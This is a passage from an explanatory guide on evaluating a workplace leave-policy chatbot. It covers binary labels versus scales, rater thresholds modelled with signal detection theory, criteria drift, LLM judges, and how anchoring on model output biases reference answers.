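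The differences were larger when people compared two chatbots directly. In one version, workers saw a reply from each chatbot at every turn and picked the one that sounded more human, and the conversation continued from there. In another, people read two finished conversations and picked the more human speaker. A chatbot with extra training on dialogue beat the Reddit chatbot in 93% of conversations with the turn-by-turn method, but in only 54% when people read whole conversations. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which counted the chatbot that won more turns as the winner of the whole conversation. The chatbot with extra training still won 81% of individual turns.

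Smith and colleagues suggest that a nonsensical reply is obvious to someone waiting for an answer but easier to miss when reading a transcript. Comparing whole conversations worked slightly better for a large chatbot and a small one, which differed more subtly. In the final 1-to-5 ratings, later replies seemed to count for more than earlier ones, perhaps because people remembered them better.

It makes sense to label every answer the leave assistant gives, because a wrong limit in the second reply matters even if the chat ends pleasantly. A single question at the end can cover problems that no individual label shows, such as the assistant repeating itself.

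### Choosing questions more evenly

A team can keep the advantages of live rating and still get comparable results by dividing the session into parts. For the leave assistant, 40 of the 100 questions could form a core set that every rater puts to every version in the same words. Emails that staff have sent to the personnel department would be a good source of these questions.

Another 40 questions could follow fixed quotas, for example ten each on carry-over, sick leave, parental leave and part-time work, with raters choosing their own wording. Quotas keep raters from spending the whole session on one failure. The quotas can differ from the real mix of questions if the team knows that mix and corrects for it. The officer who asked 50 simple and 50 combined questions got a Good rate of 70%. If 80% of real questions are simple, the team can weight the two results accordingly (0.8 × 90% + 0.2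 × 50%) and recover the rate of 82%.

Raters also need help to avoid repeating themselves. In *DynaSent*, Potts, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked crowdworkers to write sentences whose positive or negative tone a model would misjudge. Many found the same trick, such as "They said it would be great, but they were wrong", and used it dozens of times. When the researchers gave workers a sentence from a real online review to edit, the workers wrote longer sentences with a more varied vocabulary. An officer could adapt a staff email in the same way. For whole conversations, Cho and colleagues started every moderator bot from a shared set of opening exchanges and fixed the length at three turns.

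The officer can use the last 20 questions to explore freely, following up on anything odd and trying to make the assistant give wrong answers. The team should report these questions separately, preferably as a list of distinct faults instead of a percentage. Ten wrong answers about carry-over would then be listed as one fault, an outdated document, and the engineers could add one or two of those questions to the core set for the next version.

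## What a Good or Bad label records

A Good label records that the answer seemed good enough to the personnel officer at the moment of the click. The label depends both on how good the answer seemed and on the officer's *threshold*, which is how good an answer must seem before the officer accepts it. A lenient officer and a strict one could have the same opinion of all 100 answers and still report different Good rates.

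### The threshold as a number

*Signal detection theory*, a standard model in psychology for yes/no decisions based on uncertain evidence, separates these two things. Suppose a number represents the rater's impression of how correct each answer is. Some wrong answers look more correct than others, and the model assumes that their impressions follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, written N(0,1). Impressions of right answers follow a bell curve of the same width but with a higher mean, N(d′,1). The rater marks an answer Good if its impression is above a threshold, c.

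The distance d′ (pronounced "d-prime") measures how well the rater can tell right answers from wrong ones. An officer who opens the policy has a higher d′ than one who relies on memory, and at a d′ of 0 the labels are unrelated to correctness. The threshold c measures only how readily the rater clicks Good.

Suppose that 80 of the leave assistant's 100 answers are right and the officer has a d′ of 2.17. With c at 0.52, 95% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones are above the threshold. The officer therefore marks 76 right answers and 6 wrong ones Good, which gives the Good rate of 82% from the invented session. Other thresholds give other rates:

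| Threshold c | Right answers marked Good | Wrong answers marked Good | Good rate | Share of labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 50% | 89% | 89% |
| 0.52 | 95% | 30% | 82% | 90% |
| 1 | 88% | 16% | 73% | 87% |

The assistant and the officer's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones are the same in all three rows, and the share of correct labels hardly changes. An officer could label about as accurately on Monday as on Friday and still report Good rates 16 points apart.

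This can give a better version a lower Good rate than the old one. Suppose the engineers halve the errors, so that 90 of 100 answers are right, but a stricter rater, with c = 1, tests the new version. Its Good rate is then about 81%, below the old version's 82%.

No threshold is right for every purpose. The best one depends on how common wrong answers are and how much harm each kind of mistake does:

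c = d′/2 + ln[(share wrong × cost of a false Good) / (share right × cost of a false Bad)] / d′

If both mistakes are equally bad, the officer in the example does best by setting the threshold c at about 0.45, which produces the fewest errors. Because four answers in five are right, it makes sense to rate doubtful ones Good. If a false Good does four times as much harm as a false Bad, the best threshold rises to about 1.09, and the Good rate falls to 72%. A low Good rate can therefore come from a rater who is sensibly careful.

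Looking things up makes the threshold matter less. With a d′ of 4, moving c from 1 to 2 lowers the Good rate only from 83% to 79%, because few answers leave an impression between those two values. For questions about leave, opening the policy every time probably helps more than any advice about how strict to be.

To find a rater's threshold, which the labels alone can't show, someone has to check a sample of the answers and find what share of the wrong ones the rater marked Good. A share of 30% puts the threshold at 0.52, because 30% of a standard bell curve lies above that point. The share of right answers marked Good then gives d′, and with both shares the team can also correct the Good rate for the rater's errors. Real impressions won't form such neat curves, so these numbers are only a guide to the size of the effect.

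The same calculation works for an LLM judge. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) asked 26 language models to predict whether users of a Chinese AI assistant had liked or disliked each of 2,000 answers, half of them liked and half disliked. They also trained their own judge on about 17,000 other rated answers. The last two columns of the table below apply the calculation to three of the published results.

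| Judge | Liked answers it marked Good | Disliked answers it marked Bad | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.7% | 11.6% | 55.6% | 1.55 | −1.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.1% | 61.5% | 75.3% | 1.52 | 0.29 |
| Judge trained by Hong and colleagues | 82.1% | 72.4% | 77.2% | 1.51 | 0.59 |

DeepSeek V3 had very low accuracy because it marked nearly everything Good, but its d′ is about the same as that of the other two. Hong and colleagues conclude from their trained judge that predicting user feedback is a learnable skill, but on this calculation the training mainly produced a better threshold for marking answers Good. The estimate for DeepSeek V3 is uncertain because it depends on only three liked answers that the model marked Bad.

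### What two options leave out

A Good/Bad label doesn't record how wrong an answer is. If the limit is 5 days, answers of 6 and 50 days both get a Bad, though only the first is likely to mislead anyone. The label also doesn't record the kind of error, so that is lost unless the rater adds a comment.

Partly right answers cause the most trouble for the Good rate. Suppose the policy allows staff to carry over 5 days if their manager approves, and the assistant gives the 5 days but leaves out the approval. One officer marks this Good because the number is right, and another marks it Bad because someone might rely on it and book a holiday without approval. If 15 of the 100 answers are like this, the two officers' Good rates can differ by 15 points even if they agree about the policy. A simple rule prevents most of these differences, such as marking an answer Bad if a person who acted on it would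 do something wrong.

Software that learns from Good/Bad labels has to infer which criteria an answer met. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes EvalGen, a research tool that uses a person's thumbs up and thumbs down to choose automatic checks for a model's outputs. EvalGen treats a thumbs up as a pass on every criterion. A thumbs down could mean a failure on any of them, so users can add a written comment. The researchers chose thumbs because grading each criterion separately would take too long. One person who tried the tool wanted more detailed grading, because some criteria had to pass every time and others could sometimes fail.

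A Bad label can also record a problem other than an incorrect answer. In Hong and colleagues' data, accuracy was the main reason people liked answers, but the most common failure in disliked answers was excessive length. A team that read those dislikes as factual errors would spend its time fixing the wrong problem.

Another problem with like and dislike buttons in ordinary products is that hardly anyone clicks them. In about 40,000 conversations, Hong and colleagues counted 65 dislikes, while their software detected 10,337 cases where users repeated a question and 4,773 where they rephrased one. Some people repeat a question for other reasons, but clearly most dissatisfied users didn't click the button. In a live rating session the rater is supposed to label every answer, so a missing Bad is stronger evidence that the rater found the answer acceptable.

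Good/Bad labels lose a lot of detail, but they take raters little thought and give the team a number anyone can understand. Raters don't have to agree on the difference between a 3 and a 4. Yan's *AlignEval*, a 2024 article about a free app for building LLM judges, claims that two-way labels are more accurate, faster and less tiring.

That is plausible, but Yan offers no measurements, and one of his examples doesn't fit very well. He cites Meta's Llama 2, whose developers found collecting preferences between two answers much faster than writing sample answers. Choosing between two answers is a different task from judging one alone, and almost any kind of rating is faster than writing an answer.

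### Scales, rubrics and pairs

A scale from 1 to 5 records degree, so the officer can give a 3 to the answer that omits the manager's approval. But it has four thresholds for raters to disagree on, while a Good/Bad label has one. If the team reports the share of answers that scored 4 or more, it has turned the scale back into a Good/Bad label, though it can still check how much the result changes with a cut-off of 3.

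Hong and colleagues compared two-way labels with scales and found no advantage for the scales, but nearly all of the comparison tested LLM judges. Three language models rated answers with two-way labels, with scales ranging from 1–4 to 1–7, and with scoring guides from earlier research. They recognised between 55.7% and 65.1% of the disliked answers with two-way labels, between 42.6% and 59.4% with the scales, and between 20.0% and 42.4% with the scoring guides.

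The comparison also favours two-way labels because the models had to predict a two-way click. Any scale has to be cut somewhere before it can match a like or a dislike. Hong and colleagues caution that their results don't mean user experience is two-way. The comparison therefore gives little reason to take a five-point scale away from a personnel officer.

Adding a neutral option between positive and negative didn't help the models either. Many of them labelled the difficult disliked answers neutral, and the share labelled this way reached 38.5% for Claude models. A human rater with 100 answers to get through might be tempted to do the same. If a team wants a third button, "Can't tell without checking" is better than "Neutral", because a colleague who sees it will know to check the answer.

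Coarse scales also produce ties, where the scores don't show which answer is better. In a small test with 30 pairs of answers, Hong and colleagues found that 60% of the pairs tied when each answer was scored separately from 1 to 4. Good/Bad labels will usually produce even more ties because they allow only two scores.

A *rubric*, a list of criteria with points for each, splits the judgment into smaller ones. For the carry-over question, it might give one point each for the right limit, the approval and the deadline, so the team can see which part was missing. Someone has to write the list, though, and a good answer gets no credit for anything that person didn't think to include.

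*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested rubrics against pairwise comparison with 51 practising lawyers, who had a median of 10 years' experience. Its 30 tasks were of the kind that large law firms do for clients, such as rewriting an indemnification clause in the client's favour. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers, under instructions to produce excellent, good or intermediate work. For each task they took on, the lawyers judged one answer from each level, either by scoring all three with a rubric written by legal experts or by comparing them in pairs.

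| | Rubric | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Individual judgments that favoured the better answer (50% = chance) | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling the lawyers' judgments | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per judgment | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

Single choices in pairwise comparison were wrong about a third of the time. The high correlation of 0.908 comes from pooling about 17 judgments of each pairing per task. For an employer with one personnel officer, the first row is the relevant one.

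The rubrics did badly partly because they often gave the same points to answers from different levels. This happened in about three quarters of the single-criterion comparisons. A better rubric might have done better, so the results don't show that rubrics in general are this weak.

The pairwise results also benefited from a flaw in the intended order, because the better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. To measure the effect of length, Yang and colleagues had the model rewrite the weaker answers until they were longer than the excellent ones. Twelve of the lawyers, who had already judged the originals, then judged 300 of the altered pairs. They preferred the excellent answer in 70.3% of the original pairs but only 43.7% of the altered ones.

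The researchers split the first figure into 50 + L + Q, where L is the part that goes with length and Q is everything else. If reversing the lengths changes L to −L and leaves Q unchanged, the second figure is 50 − L + Q. L is half the difference between the two figures, or 13.3 points, which leaves 7.0 for Q. About two thirds of the advantage over chance is therefore associated with length.

A good part of pairwise comparison's lead over rubrics may come from the length of the documents, which the lawyers could see before reading them. This doesn't prove that the lawyers were simply impressed by length, because a longer legal analysis may cover more exceptions, and the rewriting may have changed more than the length. The estimate is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval for Q's share that runs from 5.8% to 56.5%.

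*JudgmentBench* didn't include Good/Bad labels, so it can't show whether they would have beaten either method. In the signal detection model, a rater who sees a right and a wrong answer side by side picks the one that gives the stronger impression, so their threshold doesn't matter. The difference between the two impressions has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, so an officer with a d′ of 2.17 would pick the right answer about 94% of the time, however strict or lenient they were. By the same formula, the lawyers' 66.9% corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.6, so they had a much harder job than someone checking a number against a policy.

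The better of two answers can still be wrong, so it seems best to check the leave assistant's facts with Good/Bad labels, with a comment on every Bad, and to compare answers in pairs only to decide which of two correct versions explains the policy better.

### The threshold moves during a session

So far the officer has had one threshold for the whole session, but real raters change their standards as they go. The clearest account of this comes from the EvalGen study. Shankar and colleagues recruited nine people who build software with language models, including engineers, startup executives and consultants. Each thought aloud while using the tool for up to 40 minutes.

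Participants judged outputs from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had been told to extract up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets, describe each name in a sentence, and leave out hashtags. Participants could write their own criteria, have the software suggest some, or grade some outputs first. They then saw one output at a time and clicked a thumbs up or down. Some stopped after 10 grades, while others continued for up to 10 minutes.

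Grading changed what the participants were looking for, which Shankar and colleagues call *criteria drift*. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new type of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first rejected any output with an item that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how often outputs contained such items, they wanted to accept any output in which most items were proper nouns.

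Another participant noticed that the model sometimes copied a hashtag such as #Nike and sometimes wrote only "Nike". The instructions had seemed clear until then, but the participant had to decide whether omitting the # sign broke them. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the participant said.

Accepting "most" instead of "all" lowers the threshold, while deciding that "Nike" without the hash is acceptable changes which answers count as right. The second kind of change is harder to spot in the records because the officer may be as strict as before, but about something else.

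Suppose the officer rating the leave assistant starts by checking only the number of days. At the thirtieth question, the assistant mentions that a manager has to approve the carry-over, and the officer realises that earlier answers should have mentioned this too. From then on, the officer marks any answer that omits the approval requirement Bad, but the earlier answers that omit it are still in the file as Good.

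The overall Good rate can fail to show a change in the officer's threshold. If the threshold is 0 for the first 50 questions and 1 for the last 50, the Good rate is 89% in the first half, 73% in the second and 81% overall. A steady threshold of 0.52 would give almost the same overall rate. But if the first half was about annual leave and the second about sick leave, the team will conclude that the assistant is much worse at sick leave, when the officer had actually become stricter.

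One participant in the EvalGen study twice gave a thumbs down to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades. Labels given this way agree with one another but no longer record what the rater thinks.

The study is good evidence that drift happens, but not of how large it is, because it had only nine participants and one task, and Shankar and colleagues didn't measure how many labels would have changed if people had started again. Their claim that nobody can fully settle the criteria before judging outputs goes further than this evidence. The task also involved names in tweets, which have no official policy that a rater can check. The leave question does have one, and the limit on carried-over leave was already 5 before the officer asked, so drift is more likely to affect how complete or clear an answer has to be than which number is correct.

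Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) later studied criteria without the grading. For *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, they interviewed five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, and ten people who had used such services as clients or students. Each participant read a request to a language model, such as one for dietary advice for a woman with Crohn's disease, and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then read three models' answers and revised or added to their criteria. The researchers also had five language models write criteria in the same two steps.

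People wrote about as many new or revised criteria after seeing the answers as they had written before. Many of these later criteria addressed real faults in the answers. When an answer about weight loss recommended diets that a dietitian considered harmful, the dietitian added a rule against the paleo diet and carb cycling. It would be hard to list every bad diet in advance, and reading the answers showed which ones mattered.

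Other new criteria described what the answers already did. After reading an answer with a clear layout, one dietitian added that foods should appear in a bulleted list. Before seeing any answers, the dietitians had written no criteria about visual format or whether the text was easy to understand. Afterwards they wrote an average of 1.4 about format and 4.2 about ease of understanding. The language models' later criteria followed the answers even more closely than the dietitians' did, mostly reflecting what was already there without addressing what was missing.

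Szymanski and colleagues ask whether this is still drift or a kind of overfitting, in which the standard comes to match the outputs it is supposed to judge. Such overfitting is a real danger in a live session. If the leave assistant always gives a neat list and never mentions the manager's approval, the officer may start expecting neat lists and forget the approval. The Good rate then rises because the officer has got used to the assistant.

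Some of the new criteria may have come from having more time to think, since no group got a second round without seeing the answers. The participants also wrote criteria without labelling anything Good or Bad. The study therefore supports the claim that seeing outputs changes people's standards, but it can't show how much this would change a Good rate.

### Exploring first, then freezing the criteria

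Yan thinks teams should welcome this change. In his view, people who write criteria before looking at any outputs write some that are useless because they cover faults that rarely occur, such as spelling mistakes, or demand things the technology can't yet do. In his app, users must therefore label at least 20 outputs as pass or fail before they can write any criteria, and he recommends labeling 50 to 100.

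This is good advice for finding out what is wrong with a system but less good for measuring one, because the rater gives the first labels before deciding what to look for. AlignEval then uses those labels to score an LLM judge. If the rater was lenient for the first 20 outputs and strict for the next 30, a judge that applies one standard throughout will seem to make mistakes.

To tell whether Tuesday's version is better than Monday's, a team needs to apply the same standard to both. Criteria fixed before anyone has seen an answer would be consistent, but they might be bad. A sensible compromise is to let the criteria develop for a while, stop changing them, and then re-rate all the answers, including the earliest ones, with the final version. This approach follows from the findings on drift, though neither Shankar and colleagues nor Szymanski and colleagues tested it.

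Before the first question, the officer writes down the few things an answer must get right, such as the limit, the approval and the deadline. Yan would advise against even this, but the dietitians and teachers wrote many of their most specific criteria at this stage, drawing on professional knowledge that the answers might not contain. The officer can also return to this short list after reading 50 neat but incomplete answers.

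The officer then asks perhaps 30 questions and labels the answers, changing any criterion that turns out to be unhelpful. These labels are notes and shouldn't count toward the Good rate. For each new criterion, it helps to ask whether staff need it or the assistant just happens to do it. Staff would need the approval, but probably not the bulleted list.

After that, the officer writes the final criteria on one page, including a rule for partly right answers and two or three borderline examples with their labels. The officer dates the page and doesn't change the criteria until the measurement is finished. If a new kind of fault appears at question 70, the officer describes it in a comment but applies the old rule.

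The officer then relabels all the saved answers under the final criteria, starting with the first and including any from an older version that the team wants to compare. The software should hide the old labels so that the officer doesn't feel obliged to agree with them, and shuffle the answers so that any remaining drift is spread across topics and versions. At a minute per answer, 100 answers take less than two hours.

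This second pass is no longer live rating, so the team should also keep the first labels for questions about how the conversation felt, such as whether it was pleasant.

The two sets of labels also show how much the officer's standard changed. If 12 of the first 50 labels changed but only 2 of the last 50 did, the criteria had probably settled by the end. If labels changed as often near the end, the officer may need to explore for longer, or the written criteria may still be too vague to apply consistently.

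Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever become final. They compare raters to courts, which keep refining their standards as new cases arrive, and point out that people may have to regrade whenever the outputs change. For example, an assistant that starts to draft leave requests will raise questions that the written criteria don't cover. The team can then revise the criteria, but it has to regrade the old assistant's answers under the revised criteria before comparing the two versions' Good rates.

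Even with written criteria, the officer may gradually become more lenient. An easy way to check is to mix 20 old answers into each new session, without identifying them as old, and compare the new labels with the original ones. If the officer marked 16 of them Good in March and now marks 19 Good, part of any improvement in the new version's Good rate may come from more lenient labeling. With only 20 answers, a difference of one or two could easily be chance.

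## Writing the reference answer before or after seeing the model's

The personnel officer has already read the assistant's answer of 10 days by the time they type the correct carry-over limit. Seeing that answer first can influence the one they write, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*. The officer can avoid it by writing the reference answer first, but that adds work to every question, including the many that the assistant gets right.

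Suppose the policy lets staff carry over up to 5 days with a manager's approval, and they must use the days by the end of March. The assistant answers that staff can carry over up to 10 days, and that these will appear in their balance automatically in January.

### Three orders of work

| Order | What the officer knows when writing the reference | What the officer knows when labelling | Likely reference |
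|---|---|---|---|
| Write, read, label | The question and the policy | The question, the policy, the reference and the answer | 5 days, with a manager's approval, to use by the end of March |
| Read, label, write | The question, the answer, their own verdict and whatever they have looked up | The question and the answer, and the policy if they have opened it | 5 days, not 10 |
| Read, label, edit | The same, with the answer's full text in the box | The same | 5 days, which will appear automatically in January |

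An officer who writes the reference answer before seeing the assistant's can't copy its mistakes but can still make their own, for example by using last year's policy. They may also want to revise the reference after reading the assistant's answer, which is reasonable if it reminds them of a real condition they left out. The software should keep both versions, because only the earlier one is independent of the assistant.

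An officer who labels the answer before writing the reference tends to write only a correction of the mistake. For example, "5 days, not 10" is correct, but it omits the approval and the deadline because the officer was thinking about the number. An officer who had marked the answer Good would also have a reason to write a reference that agreed with it.

Editing produces the worst reference in this example. The officer changes one number and keeps the rest, so the approval and the deadline are still missing. The word "automatically" also suggests that nobody has to approve anything. A later version that correctly mentions the manager will contradict the reference.

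### What people leave in when they correct a machine

Most of the evidence for this comes from tasks that are easier to score than a chat answer. One is parsing, where a program works out the grammar of a sentence, such as which noun is the object of which verb. Researchers often make reference analyses by having people correct a parser's output.

*Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) tested this practice on 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. For each sentence, one student wrote an analysis from scratch and a second student corrected it. Two more students corrected the outputs of two parsers, Turbo and RBG. Nobody told the correctors whether a person or a program had produced the analysis.

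The researchers then scored both parsers against all three sets of references. Each score below is the percentage of words for which the parser got both the governing word and the grammatical relation right.

| How the students made the reference | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| By correcting a person's analysis | 82.29 | 82.05 |
| By correcting Turbo's output | 89.16 | 84.86 |
| By correcting RBG's output | 84.42 | 87.87 |

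The parsers tied when a person had written the first draft of the reference. When the reference was corrected parser output, the parser whose output the students had corrected won. The other parser also gained 2 to 3 points, which suggests that the two parsers' outputs shared some patterns that the correctors left unchanged.

The parsers might have scored higher because they were right and had steered the correctors away from human mistakes. To check this, a fifth student ranked the competing versions wherever they differed. The version that started with a person ranked higher in 57% to 64% of cases. This rose to between 74% and 85% when a corrector had approved something that only one of the parsers proposed, but was only 52% to 58% when both parsers had proposed the same thing, so many of those shared proposals were probably as good as the human ones.

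The correctors had trained for two months and annotated for another five, and their file format required them to remove a mark beside each word to approve it. The personnel officer has no such training or marks, although a leave limit is much easier to check than a grammatical relation.

Seeing a suggestion can anchor people even when they don't have to edit it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), crowdworkers read 200 excerpts, mostly a few sentences long, from conversations in New York about vaccination and community health. They picked the themes that applied to each excerpt from a list of 20. Some worked alone, while others saw themes GPT-4 had suggested, either listed below the excerpt or already highlighted. Five people judged each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

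Without suggestions, the crowd chose 40% of the themes GPT-4 had picked. With suggestions, it chose 81% to 87% of them, including in the group that knew the suggestions came from AI. The crowd applied one theme, basing decisions on data, to 19 excerpts when GPT-4's suggestions appeared in a list, up from 4.

Schroeder and colleagues also scored GPT-4 against both sets of human labels using F1, which penalizes both missed and wrongly added labels and is 1 for a perfect match. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels people had chosen alone and 0.79 against those they had chosen with its help. The corresponding scores for a second model, Llama, were 0.44 and 0.79.

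Some of the unaided labels may have been wrong. With 20 themes to consider, people working alone probably overlooked some that a suggestion would have brought to mind. The themes were also open to interpretation, and even unaided workers often disagreed about them. GPT-4's true score may therefore lie between the two figures.

An officer with the policy open should be less easily influenced by the assistant's answer on the number of days. The missing approval is closer to what happened in these experiments, because nothing in the answer prompts the officer to look for it. Neither experiment had people read an answer and then write their own in an empty box, so the size of the effect on an officer who labels first is more of a guess.

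### When corrected answers become the test

Mistakes missed in editing do more damage once a team uses the references to compare versions. Suppose the old assistant answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. The officer edits its answers into references and catches 15 of the 20 mistakes, which leaves 5 wrong references. The old assistant then matches 85 of the references, because its 5 uncaught mistakes count as matches along with its 80 right answers.

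Suppose a new version answers 85 questions correctly, and its mistakes are unrelated to the old ones. It will be right on about 81 of the 95 questions with correct references. On the other 5, it fails whenever it gives the right answer. The new version therefore scores about 81%, compared with 85% for the old one, although its true accuracy is 5 points higher.

In general, if the old version's error rate is e, the new version's is e′, and the officer catches a share r of the old mistakes, the scores are:

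Old version: 1 − re

New version: (1 − e′)(1 − (1 − r)e)

If the officer catches everything, r is 1 and both scores are accurate. A new version usually repeats some of the old one's mistakes, so the distortion will be smaller than in this example, but it always favours the version whose answers the officer edited.

Amazon's translation service has had a similar problem. Translators there correct machine translations, and when the company moves to a better system, its existing corrections are still of the old system's output. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) compared 24,220 of these corrections, from English into Hindi, with the output of the old system and a newer model. Turning the old output into the correction took about 43 edits per 100 words, compared with 52 for the new output. The correction was closer to the old output in 55.3% of cases and closer to the new output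 in 23.7%.

Anchoring is the most natural explanation for this, since the translators' job was to change the old system's text only where it needed changing. But translators working from scratch might also have chosen words closer to the old system's, and Dhaipule and colleagues had no translations made from scratch to compare.

The researchers then trained the newer model in several ways and tested each result on 5,000 new segments. Their method, StalePO, did best on quality checks, raising the share of translations that passed all seven by 14.9 percentage points. But with translators' corrections as the references, StalePO came last on three of the four standard measures and second to last on the other. Training the model to imitate the corrections gave the best score on BLEU, which counts matching sequences of words. It raised BLEU by 8.4 points but the share of translations that passed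 all the checks by only 1.8 percentage points.

Style explains part of this reversal. Amazon's guide called for everyday borrowed words, such as the English "enter" in Hindi spelling, while the corrections used a formal Hindi word. StalePO also made the translations somewhat less accurate, so whether it ranks first depends on how much a customer cares about style. A language model did the main quality checks. Professional translators confirmed StalePO's gain on 2,000 segments, but they didn't check the full ranking.

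References can also favour one competitor without any editing. Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026), in *Same Output, Different Gold*, examined a collection of customer-service texts in six languages. Two annotators had independently marked personal information, such as names and tax numbers, in each text. The pipeline was supposed to send disagreements to a third pass, but for about 11% of the texts it didn't, and the software kept Annotator A's version. No public description of the collection mentioned this rule.

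An expert had later marked a sample from scratch, so the researchers could score the same work against two references, using F1 on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Work scored | Against the collection's own reference | Against the expert's reference | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 91.62 | 86.67 | 4.95 |
| Annotator B | 88.79 | 86.79 | 2.00 |

Annotator A's lead of almost 3 points disappears when the reference changes. In Hindi, A's score alone moved by 7.55 points.

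These scores were for people's work, and Kulshreshtha and colleagues caution that model outputs might behave differently. The large change occurred because A was partly being marked against A's own work. When the researchers kept only the 135 texts where the reference matched neither annotator, A's lead was close to zero, but the sample was too small to be conclusive. The flaw in the pipeline is the useful part of the result for the leave assistant, because when an officer edits its answers into references, the assistant is also marked partly against its own work.

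A team that has inherited references can test for this by counting how many are nearly identical to a stored answer from some version of the assistant. It can also ask a second person to write new references for 50 questions without seeing any answers, then score both versions of the assistant against the old and new references. If the gap between the versions changes by much more than a question or two, the old references probably favour one version.

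### How a visible reference affects the label

Writing the reference first keeps the assistant's answer from influencing it, but the reference can then influence the label. The rater may underrate a correct answer that is phrased differently or overrate a poor one that repeats the reference's wording.

*Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation* (Fomicheva and Specia, 2016) tested this with 100 machine translations from Chinese. Without seeing the Chinese, twenty English speakers, all translators or language researchers, rated from 1 to 5 how much of a human translation's meaning the machine's version expressed. The researchers split them into four groups of five, and each group had a different professional translation as its reference.

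The groups' average scores for the same 100 translations ranged from 1.98 to 2.74. The machine translation "But all this is beyond the control of you" averaged 3.4 next to the reference "But all this is beyond your control" and 2.0 next to "However, you cannot choose yourself."

The effect in ordinary work is probably smaller, because Fomicheva and Specia deliberately picked sentences whose machine translations were much closer to some references than to others. With only five people in each group, one group may also have been stricter than another. Agreement between raters differed less. Measured with a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, it was 0.373 for pairs who had the same reference and 0.330 for pairs who had different ones. Ma, Graham and colleagues dispute the finding in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*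 (2017), so it is best to treat the bias as a plausible risk of uncertain size.

Fomicheva and Specia recommend judging translations against the original text where possible. For the personnel officer, the equivalent of the original text is the policy. If an answer differs from the reference, the officer should reread the policy clause before clicking Bad. This takes a few seconds and also catches mistakes in the reference.

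### A list of facts instead of a model answer

The four professional translations in that experiment show why one reference is rarely enough. All four teams followed the same guidelines, which stressed faithfulness to the original. Yet the average similarity between their translations in the full collection was only 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the measure allowed for synonyms and paraphrases.

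Those translators had a fixed text to work from. If an employee asks the assistant how to plan their leave before moving to part-time work, several plans may be sensible. The officer can write one of them as the reference, but an answer that recommends another isn't wrong. Adding a second and third reference helps a little, though the officer can't list every good plan.

For questions like this it is usually better to write a short rubric of required facts. The list for the carry-over question could be:

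- The limit is 5 days.
- A manager has to approve.
- Staff must use the days by the end of March.
- Nothing else in the answer contradicts the policy.

The officer, or an LLM judge, marks each fact as present, missing or wrong, and the answer is Good if all are present and nothing is wrong. The wording no longer matters. If the employer raises the limit to 6 days, the officer changes one line.

A full-text reference also includes choices unrelated to correctness. Kulshreshtha and colleagues found that when annotators marked the same stretch of text, they agreed on the type of information about 97% of the time. They disagreed mostly about where an item began and ended, such as whether a title is part of a name, and strict matching counted these differences as errors. Similarly, a reference answer about leave might begin with the deadline or use "working days", and an automatic grader could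 penalise an answer that does neither.

The last item on the list matters because the others don't cover false additions. Without it, an assistant could mention all three conditions, wrongly say that unused days are paid out in April, and still pass.

Lists don't work as well when quality depends on judgment or style. If the assistant drafts a letter asking a manager for extra leave, the letter could include every required fact and still be rude. Yang and colleagues' lawyers had trouble separating better legal drafts from worse ones with a rubric. Comments or a comparison between two drafts are more useful in such cases. By contrast, a question with one short correct answer, such as which department handles sick notes, needs only a single reference answer.

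Reading the model's answers can also anchor a list of criteria. In the study by Szymanski and colleagues, the dietitians added criteria for features that the answers already had. The officer should therefore write the list from the policy, preferably before reading an answer.

### Reference answers written with AI

A tired rater can also ask another AI to write the reference. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published in September on the news site 404 Media, reported that companies had dismissed contractors for doing this kind of thing. The contractors' job was to help improve OpenAI's models, for example by rating and criticising ChatGPT's responses.

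Cox had internal documents and interviews with three contractors. Two of them said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor admitted using AI and provided what they described as a termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which supplied some of the contractors, said its contracts prohibit the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it catches using them.

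This is good evidence that the practice exists and that the companies consider it a problem, but it doesn't show how common the practice is. One contractor said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands, which is an impression rather than a count, and nobody knows how many were never caught. The report doesn't separate contractors who had AI write a correct answer from those who used it for ratings or comments, and it doesn't measure whether their work was worse. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, OpenAI gave 404 Media no detailed public reply.

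AI use is hard to catch. One document tells reviewers not to use detection software because it is unreliable, so they look for repetitive words, certain punctuation and very fast work instead. They could easily suspect an honest contractor who types quickly and miss a dishonest one who edits the text and waits a few minutes.

Even a reference answer written by a different AI model isn't independent of the model being rated. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, Llama's themes matched GPT-4's with an F1 of 0.62, but neither model scored above 0.47 against unaided people. Llama would therefore have scored considerably higher against references written by GPT-4 than against those written by people.

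If the officer has another AI system write the reference answer from the same outdated policy, it will also answer 10. The reference will then match the leave assistant's answer, which will look like confirmation that 10 is right.

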